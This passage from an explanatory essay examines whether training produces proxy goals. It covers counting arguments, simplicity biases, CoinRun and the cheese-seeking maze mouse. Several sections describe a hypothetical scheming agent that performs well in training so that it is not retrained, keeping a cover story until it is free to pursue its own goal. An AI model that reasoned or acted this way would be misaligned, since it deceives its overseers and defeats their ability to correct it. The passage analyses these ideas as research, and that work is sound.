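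Even that overstates how much more an honest model needs, because a model that wants to deceive people also has to know what they would count as honest. The relevant measure is how much a network must add to pursue something it already represents. Carlsmith's example compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may well be harder to learn, but once a network has learned both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure. In each case the network needs something like a pointer to the concept, an instruction to "go for that".

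Pretraining seems to help complicated intended goals, because training can point to a concept the network already has instead of building it from scratch. This reduces the penalty on the intended goal, but gives it no advantage over a proxy whose concept is just as available. A pretrained network also has concepts of approval, applause, long answers, passing tests and high scores, and training can point to any of them.

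Some concepts could still be easier to point to than others. Carlsmith considers a toy picture in which the network keeps its concepts in a numbered database, with the simplest first. If pleasure is entry 15 and wabi-sabi is entry 125,355, writing down the first number takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. In another version, the designers' specified goal is entry 12,634 and reward is entry 35,364, which take 14 and 16 bits. Any suitable goal among the first hundred entries would take at most 7. Carlsmith uses this to show how schemers might gain a small advantage, because many goals could motivate scheming and training could select whichever took the fewest bits. Pursuing an ordinary proxy must also earn reward directly, which rules out most of the first hundred entries, but perhaps not all of them.

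Carlsmith then estimates how large such differences could be. If a network has $2^{50}$ concepts, or about a million billion, an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, a goal with a pointer of average length uses at most 50 more parameters than the simplest goal, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

How much a 50-parameter difference matters depends on how simplicity enters into training, and Carlsmith distinguishes two ways. Simplicity may contribute to reward, because a simpler goal frees parameters that the network can use to perform better. In that case the difference is negligible, since 50 extra parameters in a trillion would barely affect performance. Or simplicity may be an extra criterion that training applies even between solutions with equal reward. In that case, under the $2^{-L}$ idealisation, a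 50-bit difference would mean odds of about $10^{15}$ to one in favour of the simpler goal.

Carlsmith leans toward thinking that differences in simplicity between goals are too small to matter much, and doesn't assume that training selects solutions in proportion to their simplicity. If pointing a model at a proxy takes nearly the same complexity as pointing it at the intended goal, simplicity gives little reason to expect either one. The outcome probably depends on other factors, such as the starting weights or the strength of the features in training.

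A very strong bias toward simple goals could also give agents goals unrelated to their training tasks. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal for a network with a detailed knowledge of the world. If training selected for little besides simplicity, it should then produce agents with that goal, even if every task had been about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, partly because it ignores the path that training takes. It seems more plausible that concepts which come up constantly in training are easier to turn into goals.

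Carlsmith notes that this amendment also helps the intended goal and reward-seeking, because the specified goal and the reward are especially prominent in training. This supports the intended goal and rules out hydrogen, but it is a weaker argument against a proxy like the corner, which was present in every maze the mouse saw. Proxies by definition correlated with reward, so they tend to be prominent too.

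### Counting the wrong goals

A common reason for expecting proxy goals is that there are so many of them. Only one goal is intended for the mouse, but many others also fit the training mazes. If most of the goals that fit are wrong, training may seem likely to produce a wrong one.

Carlsmith sets out a "counting argument" of this kind for schemers. A non-schemer can score well in training only if its goal is closely tied to reward, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, since almost any long-term goal might give it a reason to perform well until it was free to act on that goal. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers would score well, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

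Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks nearly always overfit, because there are far more ways to fit the training data and fail on new data than to fit it and generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems and generalised to new ones. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right has about 430 million digits. Almost none of those functions would get even half of the other problems right.

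Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Goldstein's team trained networks with an added incentive to do badly on data held back from ordinary training. These networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53 percent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent on the new examples, even though there were bad solutions close by in the space of possible weights. Bigger networks can represent even more bad functions, yet they usually generalise better.

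Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If a falling die were equally likely to come to rest in any orientation, for instance, it would often end up balanced on a corner. Counting goals has the same problem, because someone has to decide what to treat as a single goal.

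Carlsmith's critics attack a less cautious argument than Carlsmith's own. Carlsmith calls the direct step from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" the strict counting argument, and doesn't rely on it. Suppose Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. That doesn't tell us much about where Bob ate, because he may prefer Mexican food. The number of restaurants isn't quite irrelevant, but Bob's tastes could easily matter more.

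Selection can also favour non-scheming goals even when scheming goals vastly outnumber them. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and each training step can at least halve the set of remaining goals. Then a hundred extra steps would be enough to overcome this ratio, and a large training run has far more than that. But if a proxy always agrees with the intended goal in training, the halving has to come from the inductive biases.

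Carlsmith does accept a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of ways is only a reason to consider the hypothesis. Carlsmith wouldn't give similar weight to the idea that a model tries to score well so that its developers get a raise, because that requires one very particular motive.

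Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails too, since the same reasoning would have led us to take massive overfitting seriously. But taking overfitting seriously was reasonable before anyone had trained large networks. Experiments then showed that it was much less of a problem than the counting suggested. Researchers can set the hazy argument aside for goals if they have comparable evidence about goals, but the success of networks at addition is at best indirect evidence about goals.

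### What happens if we count programs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenges the parody in a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay. He argues that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, and that neither predicts overfitting if one counts the right things, because a short specification leaves the remaining bits free to take any value, so more combinations of bits satisfy it.

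If programs are $N$ bits long and a method needs only $K$ of those bits, the others can be anything, so $2^{N-K}$ programs use that method. In the addition example, suppose a general rule for addition takes 500 bits. Memorising 992 answers takes a little over 14 bits each, or about 14,200 bits in all. The programs that add therefore outnumber those that memorise by about $2^{13,700}$ to one. Counting programs thus predicts that the network will learn to add, whereas counting functions predicted that it would overfit.

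Byrnes then argues that a count of this kind still favours wrong goals, because there are very many possible goals other than helpfulness. Correspondingly, "the goal is", completed by whatever happens to be in memory, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". An agent built to the shorter specification would have an arbitrary goal.

This argument works only if an agent with an arbitrary goal would still score well, which requires the agent to be a schemer. A mouse with a random goal would wander off, and training would correct it. Byrnes agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if scheming by an agent that understands its situation is ruled out for other reasons. For proxies like the corner, then, the corrected count doesn't show in general whether training favours the proxy or the intended goal. That still depends on which of the two has the shorter specification.

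Turner reaches a conclusion close to Belrose and Pope's, but puts more emphasis on the network's weights. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function, so an argument about what training will produce should consider how much of the space of weights leads to each outcome. Nobody understands that space well enough to say what share of it leads to scheming. Turner also points out that refuting the counting argument doesn't show that scheming is impossible.

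A reviewer in the same discussion gives the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is near 0.6. We can make a good guess despite many wrong answers when the data strongly favour some answers. In the mouse's training, however, the data did not favour the cheese over the corner.

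### Does good generalisation mean the intended goal?

On its own, this dispute would only remove one reason for expecting proxy goals. But Belrose and Pope also say that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", since otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. The objection depends on a bias of this kind.

The evidence on overfitting doesn't establish that inductive biases disfavour proxy goals, because a proxy goal isn't a case of overfitting. The mouse coped with mazes it had never seen, as long as the cheese was in the usual region. It had found a real pattern in its training data, that the cheese was up and to the right, and generalised it competently. The bias that saves networks from memorising may favour real patterns over arbitrary ones, but that wouldn't count against a proxy like this one. Economic usefulness doesn't isolate the effect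 of the bias either. When a network generalises badly, its developers collect different data and train it again, so the products that reach customers partly reflect those corrections.

Belrose and Pope also note that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little. Scheming requires an abrupt change of behaviour in response to a subtle sign that the agent is no longer under test, so this bias should count against it. They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which might struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to involve. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

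A preference for gradual change disfavours the goal of seeking cheese in the corner and avoiding it everywhere else, because the mouse's behaviour reverses when the cheese crosses an invisible line. But the preference doesn't disfavour the goal of heading for the corner. That goal is arguably smoother than chasing the cheese, since the mouse does the same thing wherever the cheese is. So even if Belrose and Pope are right about scheming, their reasons don't apply to simple proxies.

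Belrose and Pope also reply, more philosophically, that there may be no precise answer to what an agent "really" aims at. Their example, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's surroundings, small black dots are usually flies, so snapping at dots feeds it just as well as snapping at flies. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection, because selection couldn't determine which of the two the frog was after. Belrose and Pope respond that evolution and training only need to produce the right behaviour in situations that are likely to come up.

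That answers Fodor well, but it helps less with proxy goals as defined here, because the definition concerns behaviour, such as whether the frog snaps at lead pellets rolled past it.

Their hospital example raises a different possibility, that a flawed inner objective might lead to incompetence rather than competent pursuit of the wrong thing. Imagine a system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. Searching through more plans would turn up ones that fool the classifier, such as repeatedly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than lead the system to blackmail the hospital. This is a failure, but not goal misgeneralization, which requires competence. Only experiments can show how often trained agents that have learned a proxy fail in this way.

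### Proxies that are a detour to reward

Some goals lead an agent to earn reward only because it works out that doing so would serve them. Suppose an agent wants as many staples as possible. It reasons that if it scores badly, its developers will retrain it to want something else, so it does whatever scores well. Staples have nothing to do with the tasks, and the agent would behave the same way in training if it wanted paperclips.

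Simplicity might remove a goal like this. If the agent cared about high reward directly, it could skip the first step and score just as well. Let $g$ be the length of the original goal, $r$ the length of whatever machinery leads from that goal to seeking reward, and $p$ the length of a pointer to reward. A preference for short solutions favours the direct version when

$$g + r > p$$

If a proxy goal takes 10 bits to specify and its machinery takes 20, replacing both with a 16-bit pointer saves 14 bits. Over a long training run, a small but persistent pressure toward simplicity might then remove the proxy goal and its machinery.

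*Scheming AIs* describes a similar process for agents with mixed motives. Suppose training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins, and the agent comes to care about both reward and gold things in general. If gold cupcakes appear and the agent wastes time on them, it loses reward, and training should make it care less about gold things. Even without cupcakes, training may favour one motive because it is simpler or needs less reasoning, which could gradually push the agent toward a purer set of motives. Carlsmith also observes that a schemer in such a process couldn't protect its goal just by scoring well, because training would keep replacing that goal with something simpler.

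The machinery may not add much length, though. A capable planner that wants staples can work out that it should score well, using the same abilities it uses for everything else. Then $r$ is close to zero, and in the example the 10-bit goal beats the 16-bit pointer. This reasoning would still take time, since the agent has to repeat it again and again. Whether that time counts against the proxy goal depends on the bias. Byrnes notes in the comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that a pure preference for short programs doesn't depend on how long they take to run, while a preference for fast ones would penalise deception, because the agent has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Carlsmith thinks the additional reasoning might take up parameters as well.

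The simplification may also stop before the detour disappears, because policy-gradient updates shrink as an agent approaches the highest possible reward. Some other pressure, such as a penalty on large weights, would then have to keep the simplification going. There is at least a precedent in supervised learning. Carlsmith mentions cases where a network's error on new examples starts to fall again long after its error on the training examples has reached zero, possibly because longer training gives the inductive biases more time to work.

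Even if simplicity does remove the staples, the agent may be left seeking reward. In the example, the step "score well" survives because it produced the behaviour. If the agent had instead reasoned that it should do what its developers wanted, the same process could leave it with the intended goal. With perfectly accurate rewards, both versions score equally well, so the outcome depends on which concept is easier to point to.

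Reward-seeking has an advantage when rewards are inaccurate. If the scoring is wrong in 30 of the 1,000 tasks, an agent with the intended goal loses reward in those 30 unless it learns exceptions. At 20 bits each, the exceptions would raise its total from 300 bits to 900. An agent that pursues a high score needs no exceptions, because the mistakes are part of the score. Even if its concept of reward took 500 bits, its solution would still be shorter. The compression argument may therefore favour reward-seeking over both the intended goal and the broad proxies.

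In a language model that already has a concept of reward, a bias towards simplicity could therefore disfavour proxy goals without producing the goal the designers wanted. This fits Ngo and colleagues' warning that training favours simple goals whether or not they are desirable.

Kokotajlo's forecast also describes an alternative under the heading "other goals". Perhaps nearly any goal would lead a sufficiently capable agent to perform well in training. The agent might then end up with whichever of these goals was simplest or most natural. This argument relies on the same preference for simplicity but predicts an arbitrary goal instead of reward-seeking. In the notation above, the disagreement is about whether $g + r$ is larger or smaller than $p$, and nobody has measured any of the three.

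### What real networks would have to be like

Compression would favour the intended goal only if networks compressed across tasks, replacing many local goals with one shared goal. Training would also have to include enough exceptions to every short, broad proxy that the proxy and its exceptions took longer to describe than the intended goal. A thousand games with accurate score counters would include no exceptions to the proxy "increase the number on the score counter".

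The argument from existing concepts requires that a pretrained network represent the goal its designers intend, and that reinforcement connect to that concept more readily than to similar ones. For instance, a language model probably has concepts of both "true" and "what a careful reader would believe".

Belrose and Pope's evidence would count against proxy goals as well as the counting argument if the bias that makes networks generalise to similar data also made them follow the intended goal when a correlation from training no longer held. That bias would have to favour goals based on what causes the reward over goals based on features that regularly accompany it, even when those features were easier to detect.

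A bias toward simplicity can remove a proxy goal only if the proxy adds unnecessary steps to the agent's reasoning. The corner guided the mouse's moves directly, with no intermediate reasoning about reward for training to shorten. In agents that do reason about reward, the pressure toward simplicity would have to continue after reward stops improving, and the intended goal would have to be simpler to represent than reward itself.

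## What neural networks treat as simple

The compression argument used made-up bit counts, and bits may not be the right way to measure simplicity. Researchers call a solution "simple" for at least four reasons, and a network can be biased toward one kind of simplicity without being biased toward the others.

### Four kinds of simplicity

In the compression argument, simplicity means a short description length. The purest form of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the solution. No algorithm can calculate this in general, so experimenters usually compress a list of the network's outputs and measure the compressed size.

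A behaviour's volume is the share of all possible weight settings that produce it. Randomly chosen weights are more likely to produce a behaviour with a larger volume.

A feature is more available when a network needs less processing to extract it from its input. The colour of a photograph, for example, is more available than the species of the bird in it.

Computation time is the number of steps a program takes to reach an answer, and a program with a shorter description can need more of them. For example, a program that tries every route through a maze is short but slow, while a list of mazes with their solutions is long but quick to use. A network with a fixed number of layers can take only so many steps before each move, so it can't use some very short programs.

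The four measures may not agree about the mouse:

| Measure | Is the corner or the cheese simpler? |
|---|---|
| Description length | Probably the corner, because the network can store one destination and needs no rule for recognising cheese |
| Volume | Unknown for the real network |
| Availability | Possibly the cheese, because one filter can detect a yellow patch anywhere, while convolutional layers treat all positions much alike and have to infer location from the edges of the image |
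| Computation time | Probably the corner, because the network can plan a route without first finding its destination |

These rankings are guesses, and the experiments with such agents don't settle them. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) reports that its agent always learned a location rather than a feature of the goal object. It suggests that location may be simpler to learn from, that the network may represent it more prominently, or that the input may contain more distinct cues about it. The first explanation could refer to almost any of the four measures, and the other two are about availability.

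Even a network with two weights shows how much the choice of measure matters. Take the earlier example in which the mouse decides whether to enter a passage, with the corner at strength 3 and the cheese at strength 1, and ask what it does when the passage leads to the corner but away from the cheese. "Follow the corner" and "follow the cheese" are equally long, so description length gives even odds. For volume, draw the two weights at random, with every direction equally likely, and keep the draws that send the mouse into the passage in training:

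$$3w_1 + w_2 > 0$$

About 80 percent of these also satisfy $3w_1 - w_2 > 0$, so the mouse picks the corner over the cheese. Gradient training from zero always ends with $w_1 = 3w_2$, so the mouse it produces always picks the corner. With the same two features, the chance that the mouse picks the corner is therefore 50, 80 or 100 percent, depending on which bias we assume.

### Random weights mostly give simple functions

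The best-developed theory concerns the volume of weight settings that produce each function. A network's weights determine a function from inputs to outputs, and many settings of the weights give the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) called the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map and studied which functions random weights produce.

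Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. When the researchers sampled settings of the weights, some functions came up repeatedly. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice, even in their largest sample of ten billion settings. The researchers estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and all the frequent functions had outputs that compress well.

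This fits a bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights give the function $f$, $\tilde K(f)$ is its approximate Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map but not on the function. If $a$ is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound, as in the $2^{-L}$ idealisation. The bound describes the form a network's simplicity bias will take if it has one, but the evidence that it has one comes from the sampling. Because it is only an upper bound, it implies that complex functions are unlikely, but simple ones can be rare too.

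Researchers doing this early work had no way to weaken the bias and see whether generalisation got worse. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened it by using larger random weights in networks built from tanh units, which squash their input with a smooth S-shaped curve. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The strongly biased networks generalised much better when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

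Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one. This preference was still too weak to offset the number of functions with complexity $K$, which grows roughly as $2^K$. In the strongly biased networks, $P(f)$ shrinks roughly as $2^{-K}$, which cancels that growth. Each level of complexity then gets about the same total probability, even though any particular simple function is far more likely than any particular complex one.

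This cancellation is relevant to the argument about counting wrong goals. Suppose the intended goal takes 300 bits and about a million proxies that also fit the training data take 320 bits each. Each proxy is about a million times less likely than the intended goal, but together they are about as likely. So even under a strong simplicity bias, the number of proxies matters if they are only slightly more complicated than the intended goal. Their number wouldn't matter if they all took 400 bits, unless there were around $2^{100}$ of them.

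Another result gives less reason to hope that simplicity will protect the intended goal. The function that the strongly biased networks reached most often was typically simpler than the target. Half of the inputs were missing from the training data, so a simpler function could be right on every input the network had seen and wrong on some of the rest.

### How closely training follows the volume

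Developers usually train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, rather than by drawing random weights until some of them work. SGD could have biases of its own.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often training finds a function with how often random weights give it. They trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, and repeated the training a million times from different random starts. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. By this definition, about $10^{30}$ functions fitted the training images perfectly. They then estimated how often each function would come from random weights that labelled every training image correctly.

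The two distributions were very similar. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7 percent of the probability under SGD and 99.96 percent under random sampling. Under each method, a few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability. SGD's networks misclassified 1.88 percent of the test images on average, against 1.61 percent for random sampling. The distributions also matched well for pictures of clothing, for film reviews, and with several variants of SGD, though not always as closely.

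So for these tasks, most of the inductive bias is in the network before training begins. But the experiment couldn't have detected a proxy, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Two networks that differed only on unusual images would have counted as the same function. Likewise, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants the corner would count as the same function if experimenters tested them only in mazes with the cheese in the corner.

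The two-weight mouse shows that random sampling and gradient training can differ in this way. They agree on the training passage but not on how often the mouse then picks the corner over the cheese. So agreement on familiar inputs doesn't show that the two methods would agree in situations where the goals lead to different behavior.

### The bias depends on the parts of the network

The claim that neural networks prefer simple functions is also too general. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes, what order of polynomial is needed to describe the output, and how well a list of outputs compresses. The three measures mostly agreed.

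The complexity of the functions depended on the architecture. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, almost always gave simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, made the functions simpler, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, made them more complex. Making a network wider had no effect. Gradient descent could train a network built to have no preference among frequencies, but the network was practically useless because it had no bias to guide it on new inputs.

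Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, combine parts that favor simplicity with parts that favor complexity. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of text from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using new random weights for each sequence. The text was fairly compressible. Switching to ReLU units made it more compressible, and switching to tanh or sine units made it less so. A simplicity bias in language models is therefore partly a design choice, which engineers made because the results worked well on ordinary data, without selecting for what a network does when two goals fit the training data equally well.

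*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shows that the usual units aren't always best, even for ordinary accuracy. Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an outer training loop to design units, judging each design by how well networks built from it generalised. For image classification, the loop arrived at units very close to those already in common use. For numerical prediction and tabular data, it found units that led to more complex functions and did better than the usual ones. On 16 tabular datasets, the new units closed a familiar gap between neural networks and decision trees.

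The same experiments also suggest that complexity isn't the whole of inductive bias. On one image dataset, networks with standard units and networks with learned units reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so the difference came from something other than simplicity that the measure didn't capture.

### When the simpler feature is the wrong one

Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a feature that works in training but fails in other conditions. Geirhos and colleagues reviewed many cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), such as networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. Grass serves as a proxy for the cow, roughly as the corner does for the cheese.

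In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label. When they scrambled which digit went with which label, the trained networks' accuracy fell to about chance. Scrambling the vehicles made almost no difference, which showed that the networks had learned the digit and ignored the vehicle. In other tests, on artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when a more complicated one predicted the label better.

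Understanding that last finding requires a distinction that Hermann and colleagues drew in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). A feature's predictivity is how well it predicts the right answer in the training data, and its availability is how easily the network can extract and use it. They varied the two properties separately in artificial data with two features. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding even one hidden layer made a network rely too heavily on the more available feature at the expense of the more predictive one.

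In the original mazes, the corner and the cheese had almost the same predictivity, so which one the network learned to pursue depended on availability and other biases. If the designers put the cheese elsewhere in 5 percent of mazes, the corner's predictivity falls to roughly 95 percent while the cheese's stays at 100. The corner's availability doesn't change. Hermann and colleagues' result suggests that a small advantage in predictivity may not be enough to make the network pursue the cheese.

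*Neural Redshift* shows that changing a network's simplicity bias can change which feature it relies on. Each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour. The network had to output a number that rose with both the digit and the intensity of the colour, so it could use either one. Teney and colleagues then tested the network on images in which only one of the two still predicted the answer. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour. As the team shifted the bias toward more complex functions, accuracy on the digit rose, peaked at an intermediate setting and then fell.

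This is close to a direct test of the objection, at least for classifiers. A stronger simplicity bias favoured the colour (the proxy) over the digit (the intended feature). A weaker bias helped the network learn the digit up to a point, but past that point the network became worse at recognising the digit too. The experiment used a proxy that was simpler than the intended feature, so it doesn't show how often proxies are simpler, though Langosco and colleagues suggest that they are often the easier goals to learn.

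Teney and colleagues found in 2025 that different learned units could steer a network toward different features of the same images. A classifier's designer therefore has some control over which shortcut it learns, but only if they know which feature to prefer. An outer loop that measures success only on data where the shortcut still works will not select against it.

### What reinforcement learning changes

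Each of the million digit classifiers learned from the same 10,000 images. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so a small early difference between two agents can lead them to learn from different data.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory of random sampling to this case. They imagine a learner that assigns a probability to every policy, based on the episodes seen so far. Since an earlier policy generated those episodes, the learner has to correct for that. It multiplies each episode's regret by

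$$\frac{q_w(\tau)}{q_{w_i}(\tau)}$$

where $q_{w_i}(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy which collected the episode would follow path $\tau$, and $q_w(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy under evaluation would follow it.

Suppose the mouse takes the left fork in one episode out of a hundred. To evaluate a policy that always goes left, the learner counts each of those episodes a hundred times. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, because it depends on so few episodes. If the mouse never goes left, the ratio has a zero in the denominator, and the data can't be used to evaluate that policy.

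The theory predicts that policies with low complexity are learned first, where complexity means the local learning coefficient, a quantity related to volume. But Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relation between their idealised learner and SGD as an open problem. Reinforcement learning also doesn't yet have an equivalent of the comparison that found 913 shared functions, so the evidence that the theory matches real training comes from a handful of small experiments.

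Entropy bonuses are another difference. The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the available actions, and many algorithms reward it so that the agent keeps exploring. In the passage example, the mouse's average reward equals its chance $p$ of entering, so with a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy $H$, training maximises

$$p + \alpha H(p)$$

which is highest when the logit is $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the logit settles at 5 and the mouse enters 99 percent of the time. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it settles at 2 and the mouse enters 88 percent of the time, so it keeps trying the alternative.

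This doesn't by itself favour the cheese over the corner, because the bonus also acts on the weights only through the logit and so leaves them in their three-to-one ratio. More exploration can favour the cheese only if it brings the mouse to situations where the cheese isn't in the corner, and the original mazes don't contain any.

A bonus can nevertheless have lasting effects on what the network learns. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained networks to control two chaotic systems, with ten networks for each of five bonus levels. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training. All the networks had the same objective after that, but their final policies still differed. Up to a certain level, a larger initial bonus led to smaller weights, a rough sign of a smoother policy,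 and to better control when the experimenters added noise to the observations. Beyond that level, the improvement continued in one system and reversed in the other.

The experiment shows that an influence confined to early training can affect the final policy long after that influence ends. It doesn't show that entropy bonuses affect goals, because those networks all had the same task. Brown and Young's maze agents are more relevant to the question about goals, since they kept early preferences through a later stage in which those preferences served no purpose.

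Other results make it hard to recommend either more entropy or less. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied agents given a bonus for visiting a wide variety of states. They often found a way around an obstacle that was absent in training, but the study also showed that entropy bonuses can make performance arbitrarily worse when it is judged mostly by bad outcomes. For language models, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that reducing entropy with no other signal may produce a confident but not very good policy.

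### From classifications to goals

How much of this carries over to goals depends on whether the agent plans. An agent that doesn't plan can map images directly to moves. Elliott and colleagues used a version of the maze with no inner walls and the corner at the top left. A policy that moves up or left at random, whatever the image shows, will eventually reach that corner. This policy is a constant function, which is about as simple as a function can be. A policy that reaches the cheese wherever it is has to take account of both the mouse's position and the cheese's.

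A proxy that lets the network ignore part of its input will often have this advantage. The conditional goal, under which the mouse avoids cheese outside the corner, requires everything the intended goal does, plus a condition. Of the mouse's three possible goals, a bias toward simple functions would therefore favor the corner most and the conditional goal least, much as the preference for gradual change did.

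The complexity of a planning agent's behaviour is a poor guide to the complexity of its goal. If Carlsmith is right about pointers, changing the goal may take only a few bits but could change the agent's behaviour in almost every situation. The experiments on random weights measured the complexity of whole functions, some of them with only 128 possible inputs, and can't detect a difference of a few bits within a function that takes billions of bits to describe.

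Pretraining also changes which features a network can easily use. Colour was easy for a new network because it could read colour almost directly from the pixels. A language model already has concepts from pretraining, so some intended goals may be as easy for it to use as the crude features that compete with them. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from biases that the training process adds, beyond the simplicity bias of random weights.

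The evidence from classifiers therefore suggests that training favours crude proxies over elaborate ones, and that it favours the intended goal only where that goal is simple or easily available. This makes the objection look weak for small agents trained from scratch. In pretrained models, the bias could go either way, depending on which concepts pretraining has made easiest to use.

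## Which goal small agents learn when training fits two goals

Classifiers don't pursue anything, so evidence about goals has to come from agents. Researchers have trained small networks on games where a proxy and the intended goal earned the same or nearly the same reward, then tested the agents in situations where the two goals lead to different behavior. The networks started from random weights, so concepts from pretraining didn't affect which goal they learned.

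### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

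That behaviour fits at least two proxies, "move right" and "go to the wall". To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "move right" is the better description.

The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains two outputs of the network, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The algorithm uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left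 of the wall, but the agent kept going.

The actor and the critic learned different proxies from the same levels, even though they share most of their layers. Moving right always led to the wall in training, so training did not force them to agree. Fixing an agent's critic may therefore not fix its goal, because the actor could still learn a proxy from a critic that had learned the intended goal.

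The result fits a bias toward simple functions, since an agent that always heads right can ignore both the coin and the wall. But the agent didn't ignore the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often.

### Mixtures of goals

The maze mouse followed a single goal even less consistently. Mini and colleagues tested it in about 5,000 mazes that each contained a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. This network had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region, so it needed some ability to find cheese within that region, but training didn't require it to use that ability elsewhere in the maze.

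Three distances helped predict which way the mouse would go: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. A statistical model with only these distances predicted the outcome in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the decision square mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. That distance wouldn't matter to a mouse that was weighing up the length of the journey, since it can't walk through walls. Cheese seems to attract this mouse more when it looks close.

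Mini and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly map the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze.

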